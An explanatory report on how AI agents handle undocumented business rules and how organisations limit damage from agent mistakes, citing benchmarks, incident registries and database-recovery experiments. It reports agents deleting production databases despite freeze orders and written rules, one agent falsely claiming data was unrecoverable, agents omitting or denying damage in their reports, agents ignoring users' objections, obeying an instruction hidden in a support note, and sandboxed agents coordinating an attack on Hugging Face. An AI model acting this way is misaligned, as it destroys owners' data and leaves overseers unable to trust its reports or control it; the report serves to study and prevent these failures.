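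This suggests that the dispute combines two jobs, cleaning up data and writing down conventions that exist only in people's heads. Agents can increasingly handle inconsistent formats and renamed fields, so a large cleanup project may not be worth the delay. Writing down the conventions takes far less work, and better models don't remove the need for it. But the evidence for leaving data messy is indirect, because none of these benchmarks tested the same agents on the same questions with both messy and clean data. The Data Agent Benchmark could support such a test, since its creators damaged the data themselves and know what the originals looked like.

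Agents don't reliably recognise when the information they need is missing. Hex's simulated company had acquired a competitor and never linked the two sets of customer records. In one task, agents had to decide whether to approve a batch of proposed customer merges. Claude Opus 5 explained that no merge was safe, because nobody had recorded which identifiers belonged to the same customer. Claude Fable 5, at its highest effort setting, also noted that the identities had never been linked, but still recommended merging a hundred of them.

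## What happens when the process is undocumented or hidden in software?

A definition tells an agent what a record means, but the agent also needs to know what to do with it. The manufacturer requires the finance manager to approve orders above €1,000, but this rule exists only in one buyer's memory. Other rules are in written procedures that are incomplete or out of date, or in software code that the agent can't see. The agent may break a rule in any of these cases. To prevent this, someone has to ask the buyer, update the procedure, or find out what the software does, depending on where the rule is.

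### Rules in people's heads

Much of what experienced employees know is tacit knowledge, which they use but can't easily put into words. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) credits the idea to the philosopher Polanyi. The buyer could state the €1,000 rule in one sentence if anyone asked, but she would find it harder to explain why a price of €4.10 seems suspiciously low.

Some unwritten facts leave traces in other records. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find them in a simulated company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. The researchers work at Eon, which developed the simulation. One question is what discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract record shows 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer had to report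 an urgent problem, up to 15 points. The customer had reported urgent problems in four months, so the right answer is 15%.

Six models tried eight such questions three times each, in two agent programs. Claude Fable 5.1 was correct on 18 of 24 attempts in one program and 15 in the other. GPT-6 Astra got 13 and 12, and no other model got more than six. The ability to run code didn't help, although it had raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 8 to 24 out of 27 on questions whose rules were all written down.

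The agents did best when somebody had stated the rule on a call. They almost always failed when they had to work out which of several similar records the company relied on, such as an abandoned planning project and its replacement. On two such questions, the agents were right once in 72 combined attempts. The two strongest models searched less on these questions than on any others and never declined to answer, so they probably found a plausible record and stopped.

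The test covers a single invented company, and Gruenbaum and colleagues didn't measure how well people would do on it. Every answer was also somewhere in the data. If the buyer and the finance manager only discuss large orders by phone, no search will find the €1,000 rule.

### What a written procedure leaves out

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written description of how to do a task, usually kept short so that people will read it. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. To apply it, an agent has to know whether the rule covers an expense of exactly $250, who the manager is, and which system accepts the request. It may also need to know whether the amount includes tax, whether two purchases of $150 on the same day count as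 one, and who approves when the manager is away. An employee knows these things or asks a colleague.

Researchers at IBM had a language model turn a short expense procedure into instructions for an agent. Under these instructions, the agent would ask the employee who the approver was, so an employee could have named anyone. A developer then changed the instructions so that the agent looked up the manager in the personnel system.

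Real procedures have similar gaps. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clinic's registration procedure that has two separate steps for verifying a patient's insurance but doesn't explain how to verify it or why staff should do it twice. The Amazon researchers had a language model write procedures for ten fields, such as patient intake and dangerous goods, and made some harder by adding redundant details and unnecessary tools. Across 1,811 tasks, two common agent designs succeeded 27% and 48% of the time on average.

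Those scores are now history. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, quote success rates of 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a later version of the benchmark. In their own tests from July and August 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 got about 88% right with rewritten procedures. (Schabert works at Amazon Web Services, which sells the service that ran the models.)

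Rewriting the procedures raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate from 61% to 83% of tasks. Adding words such as MUST and SHOULD did almost nothing in early trials. The versions that worked named the tool for each step, gave exact thresholds and explained what to do in exceptional cases. But the clearer text also let the model guess some answers without doing the work, and excluding those guesses reduced the gain from 22 percentage points to about 18. Schabert and Peters had also corrected some procedures after pilot runs on the same tasks, so a company that rewrites its own procedures may gain less.

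Such corrections are easily lost when the procedure changes. If the company raises its limit from $250 to $300 and a model generates new instructions, the developer may have to fix the same gaps again. Nakayama and colleagues therefore extract what the developer added and store it separately. When they revised the procedures, the stored notes covered 79.5% of the new gaps.

The main result is less convincing. The reported share of regenerated instructions equivalent to the developer's version rose from 12% to 58% across eight workflows, but much of this rise seems to come from a change in grading. A language model judged equivalence, and it received extra information in the condition that scored 58%. Without one supplementary report, it judged only 29% equivalent. The comparison also covers only the instructions, so it doesn't show how often an agent would complete the work.

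### Rules that run inside the software

Even a complete procedure may omit what the company's software does automatically. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage equipment, user accounts and technical problems. The test environment contains more than 4,000 business rules, which typically change one field in response to another, and 55 workflows, which can set off longer chains of changes. In 50 of the benchmark's 234 tasks, an agent must complete a job of about 13 steps without breaking a stated rule. The others test whether models can spot violations and predict changes in the database.

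One stated rule is that nobody may receive equipment that requires a higher security clearance than they have. Suppose an employee with clearance level 3 has three devices, and the agent has to assign two more, D and E, which both require level 3.

1. The agent assigns device D and receives a success message.
2. The employee now has more than three devices, so a hidden workflow lowers the clearance to level 2.
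3. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which takes away the employee's devices that require level 3.
4. The agent still believes that the clearance is level 3. It assigns device E, receives another success message, and has broken the rule.

Gupta and colleagues ran the 50 jobs twice. In one run, the agent saw only the ordinary responses from its tools. In the other, it also received a log of the database changes after every action, but not the workflows that caused them.

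| Model | Completed, no log | Completed, with log | Completed without a violation, no log | Completed without a violation, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

The logs increased the number of tasks completed without violations from one to seven for GPT-5.1 and from two to fifteen for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with the logs, the best model failed on 70% of the tasks. One update to a problem report can produce 88 log entries, and the agents lost track of which values were current. No model recognised the tasks that were impossible under the rules, although the agents had instructions to report such cases.

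The researchers deliberately built these tasks as traps, with ten templates in five variants each, so the failure rates don't measure how often an agent would hit a hidden workflow in ordinary use. The results still show that a success message is poor evidence that an action had only the intended effect.

Many organisations can't easily give their agents these logs. Detailed logging costs money and can slow the system down, and reading the logs often requires higher permissions than the agent's task justifies. Logs also raised the cost per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from $1.79 to $3.60. Without logs, an agent would have to predict the changes, and models' predictions for short sequences of actions matched the full set of database changes less than 10% of the time on average.

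An agent can miss rules even when it has access to the program code. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent transferred old software to a new system. It carried over the rules that the code stated as explicit checks, but missed rules hidden in optional parameters and configuration values. One of the missed rules prevented users from deleting certain codes, and the program loaded part of the list of protected codes from the database only when it started.

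Hidden changes also defeat safeguards that check one action at a time. Assigning device E, for example, is harmless or forbidden depending on what happened earlier. In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a checker that examined single actions flagged 9% of these violations, while one that reconstructed the workflow's state flagged 96%.

### Recovering rules from past runs

Process mining uses the time-stamped records in a company's systems to reconstruct how a process actually runs. Suppose the manufacturer's ordering system holds 300 past orders. All 40 orders of €1,040 or more waited about a day before they went out, and all 260 orders of €980 or less went out within an hour. An analyst can infer that something delays orders above a limit between €980 and €1,040. The records don't show the exact limit or the reason for the delay, which was a phone call to the finance manager, but the analyst can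 use them to work out what to ask the buyer.

The closest measured evidence for this approach comes from an experiment in which agents also tested their guesses. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) returned to World of Workflows with four models from mid-2026. After each practice run, a language model looked for values that had changed without an obvious cause and proposed a hidden rule to explain them. Another agent then tested the rule in a fresh copy of the environment.

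| Share of tasks completed without a violation | GPT-5.6 Terra | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 35% | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| With records of the current state and checks of each action | 35% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| With recovered rules as well | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% |

The plain agents did much better than the models of early 2026, but still failed on most tasks. Checks alone clearly helped only DeepSeek V4 Pro, since a check can't account for a change it has no information about. Removing the recovered rules from the complete system with GLM-5.3-Flash lowered its score from 75% to 40%, while removing the checks lowered it only to 70%.

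Testing each guess also mattered, as GLM-5.3-Flash scored ten points lower with unconfirmed guesses. In one case, the evidence first suggested that the software raised the recorded cost only for equipment worth more than $10,000. The agent tried cheaper equipment, saw the cost rise there too, and corrected the rule. Past records might not have contained the cases needed to find this mistake. Of 54 recovered facts, 49 were fully correct and the other five missed some conditions.

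These results come from only 20 test tasks, so each task counts for five points. The test tasks were also new variants of the ten types the system had practised, whereas a company's next problem may involve a workflow that no practice run has triggered. During practice, the agents could inspect the underlying database, access that many organisations refuse. But they needed it only while learning, so a company could grant it on a test copy rather than the live system.

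### One store of rules for many agents

A company with several agents also has to give them all the same rules. If each agent has its own instructions, somebody has to find and change every copy when a limit changes. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared store of rules. A language model splits policies and procedures into entries that each contain one rule, the situations where it applies, its purpose and its source. A person approves changes, and each agent retrieves the entries relevant to its task. The researchers work at SAP Signavio, which sells process-management software.

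A test of the shared store gave a purchasing agent ten invented requests, some of which it had to refuse. Eleven rules were spread over several documents. Without access to the rules, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each acted correctly in 30% of runs. With ordinary document search, GPT-4.1 reached 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 80%. With the shared store, they reached 88% and 95% respectively.

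Document search failed on rules that apply to everything. When an employee requested notebooks without giving a cost centre, the search returned text about similar purchases but missed the finance policy that every request needs a cost centre. The agent found this rule in the store, where it was listed under all purchase requests.

The comparison put document search at a disadvantage because the search returned only five passages of about 600 characters each. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also left out the simplest alternative, giving the agent all nine documents, because they consider it unrealistic for a large company. It might work just as well for a small one.

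A shared store can also spread mistakes. Most of the remaining errors were refusals of permitted purchases, which the researchers traced to one entry whose scope was too broad. If many agents used that entry, the resulting refusals would be a shared-cause error. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also suggest adding rules from records of past runs, but tested only rules from documents.

### Letting software set the order

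An agent can skip a step even when it has been given every rule. Many organisations therefore use ordinary software to set the order of the work, as did most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed. An early design, *SOP-Agent* (2025), reached 99.8% accuracy with GPT-4 on a customer-service test. Its designers built the test themselves and warn that this biases comparisons with other agents.

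Schabert and Peters measured the trade-off in 15,475 runs on SOP-Bench. In one condition, the model received the whole rewritten procedure at the start. In the other, a program gave it one step at a time and released the next only after the model reported a result. A run counted as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools.

| Model | Followed the procedure: whole text → single steps | Correct and followed the procedure: whole text → single steps | Change in all correct answers, in points |
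|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 |

The benefit is clearest where an agent can guess the answer. In one task area, where agents had to verify information about business customers, between 31% and 49% of correct answers came from runs that bypassed the procedure when agents were given the whole text, compared with between 0% and 8% when they were given single steps. A bank that has to prove it checked a customer can't use a lucky guess, and an ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish a guess from a completed check. Newer tests such as *CXBench* (2026) therefore specify the evidence an agent has to gather as well as the result.

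Part of the improvement is automatic, because the program withholds the next step until the model reports on the current one. The threshold of half the tools is also lenient. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, giving the model one step at a time lowered the share of runs that followed the procedure, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. The evidence that single steps improve adherence is therefore solid for the small model but uncertain for the strongest ones.

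The three larger models became more predictable but lost a few points of accuracy, and single steps cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much to run. The losses were greatest in procedures with many branches, where the agent needs to look ahead. The share of runs that were correct and followed the procedure fell by an average of 21.6 points in video classification, but rose by 39.8 points on a fraud-detection procedure that models had often skipped. A fixed order therefore suits a linear checklist better than a decision tree, unless the software can also choose the right branch.

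An agent that sees one step at a time can't make up for a badly written procedure. In a pilot run, a customer-service procedure had the agent consider whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved. Agents shown one step at a time scored 14 points lower than agents shown the whole text. The cause was visible in the log of each step, and reversing the order reduced the gap to four points.

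### When good practice differs from the manual

All this assumes that the written procedure is worth following. Staff often depart from it for good reasons, so an agent that follows it exactly may do worse than they do. SOP-Bench contains an example. In one warehouse procedure, a programming error in a barcode-checking tool meant that following the procedure exactly gave the wrong result in 41% of cases, and agents that could bypass the tool scored higher. Schabert and Peters excluded this procedure from their main results.

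Researchers have long studied how practice in organisations differs from the manual. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reviews work on the gap between the rules people profess and the rules they act on. It also describes a distinction between "thin" rules, which someone can specify completely, as in a recipe, and "thick" rules, which people learn to interpret through apprenticeship. If an organisation writes down a thick rule as if it were thin, an agent may follow the wording but miss the rule's purpose.

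But what people do isn't always good practice. Suppose the manufacturer's buyer sent 10 of her 40 large orders without calling the finance manager because she was in a hurry. A system that learned only from the order records might treat approval as optional. The records can't show whether the rule is obsolete or the buyer broke a sound one, so someone with authority over purchasing has to decide.

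Some of her judgement can't be written down. A rule that flags every price unchanged for a year would have caught the outdated €4.10 price, but it would also flag every supplier whose prices are stable. The manufacturer can still write down when the agent must ask her, for example before it places a large order at a price nobody has confirmed recently.

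## What limits the damage when an agent takes a destructive action?

Better records, definitions and procedures make wrong actions rarer, but an agent will still sometimes delete something the organisation needs. The damage then depends on how much the agent could reach and whether anyone can reverse what it did. In three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, agents deleted live databases, and all three owners recovered their data from surviving copies.

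### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software companies. By SaaStr's account, he had ordered a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Replit used one database for both development and the live app, so nothing separated the agent's experiments from real data.

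The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but a rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described this rollback as covering the database. According to a heise online news report, *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demo but held real data. Replit now connects its agent to a separate development database.

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code's help. He describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from DataTalks.Club, his course platform, but he combined the two to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

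Grigorev's new computer lacked the state file, so Terraform began to build everything a second time. He stopped Terraform, asked the agent to remove the duplicates, and gave it an archive from his old computer for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the archived one, which listed the live platform, and then had Terraform destroy everything on the list. This deleted the servers, the network, the automatic backups and a database with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it after 24 hours.

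PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of the company's data loss, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, in April 2026 while the data were still missing. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on the company's test system when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

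The agent's access token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions anywhere in the account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that it did offer them, but that its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the deletion took effect at once because the agent sent it through Railway's programming interface. If the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's website, Railway would have kept it for 48 hours.

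PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Railway keeps copies at another site in case of fires and hardware failures. It then announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions by programs would have the same 48-hour delay.

Written rules didn't stop the Replit agent or the PocketOS agent. The PocketOS agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Grigorev and Crane were lucky that their providers had another copy of the data, which neither of them knew about. Three recoveries among the best-known cases don't show that providers will usually have one.

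### What incident records can and can't show

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) at the software company Anaconda collected 487 publicly reported events from 2022 to September 2026. They separate realised harm, where somebody suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where a researcher only showed that harm was possible. The Replit deletion is realised harm, while a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data is demonstrated capability, because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

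In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. This share depends on which events people choose to publish, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to cause harm. Across the whole registry, 179 of 202 real-world attacks and accidents caused harm, compared with 5 of 285 research demonstrations and vulnerability reports. If researchers published more demonstrations, the share would fall without any agent becoming safer. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raised the share from 24% to 40%.

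Calculating an incident rate would also require the total number of runs, which nobody has counted. The 81 harmful events would be one in about 12,000 runs if there had been a million, and one in about 120 million if there had been ten billion. Nobody knows how many accidents companies have not disclosed, either.

For the same reason, the registry can't show whether autonomy causes harm. Harm occurred in 54% of the recorded cases involving fully autonomous systems and 8% of those involving systems that ask for approval. But the approval group contains only one real-world attack and one accident, and almost all the rest are demonstrations or vulnerability reports.

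*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a Texas A&M University project (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), catalogues more recent cases. It contains 199 incidents suitable for closer study, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, though some of the increase must come from wider use and more reporting. In the most widely covered incident, in July 2026, agents in supposedly isolated environments started a shared message board during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals.

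Many other cases are more mundane. One AI personal assistant was told only to suggest which emails to delete. It lost that instruction when it condensed its history, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in practice, 62 had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. Of 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, all but one involved an attacker. A company that prepares only for the demonstrated attacks would therefore be unprepared for most of the recorded harm.

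### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

A news report may blame the wrong thing for an accident. Wang and colleagues tested the reported causes by rebuilding 96 incidents offline, in 108 versions. Nearly every version has a matching control with the same task but without the hazard that the report blames. The effect of the hazard is then:

effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

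In the rebuilt Replit case, the agent has to repair a search function during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek wiped the records in about half of their runs when the tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 control runs. This is good evidence that the records were lost because the tests shared the live database.

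Across all the versions, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The researchers put the hazard in the agent's path, so the higher rates aren't failure rates for everyday work. Newer models seem to do better. On the 63 versions that Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed, it caused harm in 12% of runs, while the other five caused harm in 15% to 35%.

The paper's main claim, that 89% of the versions reproduced the reported harm, is generous. In 51 of the 108 versions, none of the five models caused any harm. The researchers still counted 39 of those 51 as reproduced, because older or weaker models caused the harm or a model caused it after changes to the version. Language models also did most of the building and reviewing. When a different model independently rebuilt 11 of the incidents, only six of the new versions matched the originals on whether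 the incident repeated.

The agent's surroundings mattered far more than the choice of model. Differences between incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. On the incidents that the models repeated most, restating a rule in the user's message left the harm rate at 67% to 80%. Adding a note after each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm to one run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. But someone has to know about a hazard to write the note, and may then be able to remove the hazard instead, for example by moving tests that wipe the live database to a different database.

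### Why the same mistake can be permanent or harmless

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) asked how much of the damage depends on the database. They develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and their team also sells a commercial product. They registered their hypotheses in October 2026, before the main experiment, and sent the draft to the database vendors in November.

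In the first part of the study, scripts, not an AI, made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or changing every row instead of one, in four common database systems: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. To measure the loss, the researchers marked every 50th row in the live data as protected. Some mistakes didn't apply to every system, which left 80 combinations of mistake and system. Without a backup, 68 of the 80 permanently destroyed protected rows.

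With the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes, none of the mistakes caused permanent data loss. The researchers had made the backup just before the mistake, with no legitimate changes in between, so this result confirms that the documented methods work but doesn't predict how much a real company would recover. Restoring the data also didn't undo every change, since an administrator account that one mistake had created remained on MySQL and MariaDB.

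Only one mistake in this part, deleting a table and then cancelling the transaction (a group of changes that a user can confirm or cancel together), ended differently across the systems. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion final.

In the second part, six small open-weight models worked on nine database systems in 9,468 trials, with no backups. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as freeing disk space or clearing out test data, that contained an unannounced hazard. The table shows how often the four main models caused permanent data loss in 432 trials per system and permission level. With default rights, the agent usually had full control of the database. With least privilege (only the permissions its task needs), it could generally read, add, change and delete individual records but not remove whole tables.

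| System | Any protected rows lost: default rights | Any protected rows lost: least privilege | Original rows lost: default rights | Original rows lost: least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
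| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | no user accounts | 6.3% | no user accounts |

With default rights, agents destroyed protected rows in 14.4% of Cassandra trials, about as often as on PostgreSQL or MySQL. Cassandra's final loss was zero because it automatically saves a copy before anyone empties or removes a table, and these copies reversed every loss. ClickHouse keeps a removed table for eight minutes, which cut its loss from 15.7% to 3.9%. The researchers added the recovery test for these two systems after seeing the first results, and ran it within seconds of the mistake. A company that noticed the loss on ClickHouse after ten minutes would have recovered less.

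The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. With default rights, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four models and from 0% to 15.5% across the nine databases.

### What least privilege prevented

The table's first two results columns use the preregistered measure. On that measure, least privilege reduced losses on six of the eight systems where Kaya and colleagues could apply it. After allowing for repeated trials of the same tasks, the reduction was clear only on Valkey and Kafka.

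But the measure also counts rows lost from a spare copy of the orders table that the researchers placed next to the live data. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under default rights, only this copy lost rows. One task told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the copy, so agents that removed it were following the instruction literally.

The last two columns count only original rows. The researchers added this measure later, so it is exploratory, but it is closer to what most companies would care about. Least privilege removed the loss entirely on Valkey and Kafka, because nearly all of it came from bulk-erase commands that the agents no longer had permission to use. It made almost no difference on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, where most of the damage came from deleting or changing individual records, which the restricted agents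 could still do.

A third to just over half of the original-row losses on those four systems happened when an agent followed an instruction to delete cancelled orders that was hidden in a customer's support note. An agent that handles orders may well need permission to delete some of them, and that permission applies whatever the agent's reason for deleting them. None of these differences in original-row losses passes a strict statistical test, because each system had only about a dozen kinds of task.

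Agents also did not reliably report what they had damaged. At least 20% of the 739 trials with damage ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent reached its limit of 15 turns before it could report. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the damage. These figures come from a later correction, and the preregistered measure gave 23%, which was too low to confirm the researchers' hypothesis. Wang and colleagues found much higher rates of misreporting in their rebuilt incidents, where Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs. After an incident, comparing the database with its last backup is safer than asking the agent, as Lemkin did.

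The study has other weaknesses. The models had at most 35 billion parameters and ran on one laptop, and they completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, although the largest model tested lost protected rows as often as the smaller models in its family. No independent person checked the scoring program. Only three of the seven preregistered hypotheses passed their tests, two of them largely because of how the researchers had set up the comparison. The study is most useful for explaining which mechanisms save data, since those mechanisms don't depend on who made the mistake.

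### Keeping mistakes small and reversible

The incidents and experiments support much the same precautions. Separating production (the live system) from testing comes first, because mistakes made in testing then can't harm the live system. It would have protected the data in the Replit case and kept the new website's problems away from Grigorev's course platform. But the separation only works if commands meant for test data can't reach live data. On Valkey, such commands caused 23 of the 57 losses under default rights. The researchers had put the live data where every new connection starts, and the agents erased everything without first switching to the test database.

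Narrow credentials limit what an agent can reach when it makes a mistake. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev argues that such boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. The rebuilt incidents partly support this. When the researchers limited the agents' tools, for example with narrower credentials or spending caps, the five models caused harm in 2% to 5% of runs. The rate was 10% to 43% in versions designed to get around these limits, so the limits stop accidents better than they stop determined attackers. Limits on an agent's own permissions are also weaker when it can reach other credentials.

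Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake before the data is gone. A 48-hour delay would have saved PocketOS's database, because Crane discovered the loss almost immediately. But if an agent deletes a table at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody checks until 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later, the same delay will have expired. The delay should therefore be longer than the longest period in which nobody checks the system, including holidays.

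Backups need to be where the agent can't delete them. If two backups are each unusable 5% of the time and fail independently, both are unusable only 0.25% of the time. But the second backup adds no protection against a command that can delete both. Grigorev lost his automatic backups along with his database this way, and PocketOS lost the backups stored on its volume. Grigorev now keeps additional backups that Terraform doesn't manage, in storage that preserves earlier versions of deleted files.

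A backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work. Every night, Grigorev's system restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. The restore takes 20 to 30 minutes. The system then stops the new database and keeps it as a spare until the next night. The query shows that the database opens, but not that the data are complete. Comparing each table's row count with the previous day's would catch more problems.

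Even a perfect backup doesn't include changes made after it. If the manufacturer backs up its ordering system at two in the morning and an agent deletes the orders table at three in the afternoon, the backup is missing 13 hours of orders, or more than 1,000 if the company receives 2,000 a day, spread evenly. Many databases can also keep a running log of changes, which lets the company restore the backup and reapply the changes made up to the moment before the deletion.

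Restoring a backup works less well for errors that nobody notices right away. Suppose the agent entered wrong prices on Monday and somebody notices on Friday. Going back to Sunday's backup would correct the prices but also erase four days of good work. The company needs to correct just the affected records, which it can do only if it has logged the old and new values for each of the agent's changes. Because a restore can itself lose data, Replit asks customers to type the word "restore" before they restore a database. They will need its support staff to get the newer data back.

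### Payments and messages

Rollback returns a company's own systems to an earlier state. It can't recall a payment or an email, because these have already changed something outside the company. The company can only compensate with another action that offsets the first, such as a refund, a cancellation or a correction.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders 2,400 bearings instead of 240. If the manufacturer restores its ordering system to the hour before, the order disappears from its records, but the supplier still delivers the bearings and sends an invoice for €11,280. This leaves the manufacturer worse off, because nobody in purchasing can find the order. It should instead keep the record, cancel the order with the supplier and record the cancellation. If the bearings have already shipped, the manufacturer may have to pay to return them.

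PocketOS had this problem while working from its three-month-old backup. Newer customers were missing from its database, but Stripe, which handles its payments, still had their records and kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. He had spent the first day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, which was possible only because other companies' systems held those records.

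An organisation should log every payment, order and message, including the recipient, the amount and any confirmation number, outside the database it might have to restore. It can also decide in advance how to offset each kind of action, what that would cost and how long it would remain possible. For example, a supplier may cancel an order free of charge for an hour but refuse once the goods have shipped.

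Compensation can't undo every action. A company can ask the recipient of a confidential file to delete it, but it can't make them forget what they read. Protection against such actions has to be in place beforehand. A ten-minute delay on outgoing email gives someone a chance to stop a message, and a spending limit works even if nobody understands the fault. With a limit of €5,000 a day, an agent that malfunctions for three days can't spend more than €15,000. In Anthropic's data on its customers' agents, irreversible actions made up 0.8% of tool calls. At that rate, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would take about 16 irreversible ones, few enough for a person to approve each in advance.

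## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

Requiring a person to approve an agent's irreversible actions prevents harm only if that person notices the errors. In recent experiments with agents, people caught between 14% and about 65% of the errors they were shown. They did worst when they had to approve one small action after another, and when nothing on the screen looked wrong.

### Four kinds of review

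| Kind of review | What the reviewer must see | What she must know | What she must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The exact action, its target and the records behind it | What the action will change, and which rules apply | Refuse or correct it before it takes effect |
| Review of selected cases | The result and the evidence for it | The right answer, or how to work it out | Correct the result or send it back |
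| Supervision with power to interrupt | The agent's actions as they happen | What normal progress looks like | Stop the agent at once |
| Audit afterwards | The full log and the original records | What should have happened | Reverse the error and fix its cause |

Approvers often see too little to catch an error, even when they review every action beforehand. The manufacturer's order at €4.10 looks fine unless the approval request also shows the date of that price or the supplier's current price.

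Supervision fails when an agent acts too fast for people to react. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent incidents, describes other such cases. Agents may also ignore objections. In 25 of 42 failed interventions with less autonomous systems, the user pushed back and the system carried on or escalated. People should therefore be able to interrupt an agent with a switch outside the model, such as one that cuts off the agent's access, rather than having to rely on a message.

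An audit finds errors too late to prevent them, but it can still reduce the total loss by shortening the time a fault keeps producing wrong orders.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers wrote instructions and lists of forbidden actions, agreed on a plan with the agent, split the work into small pieces, and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because the pieces were small.

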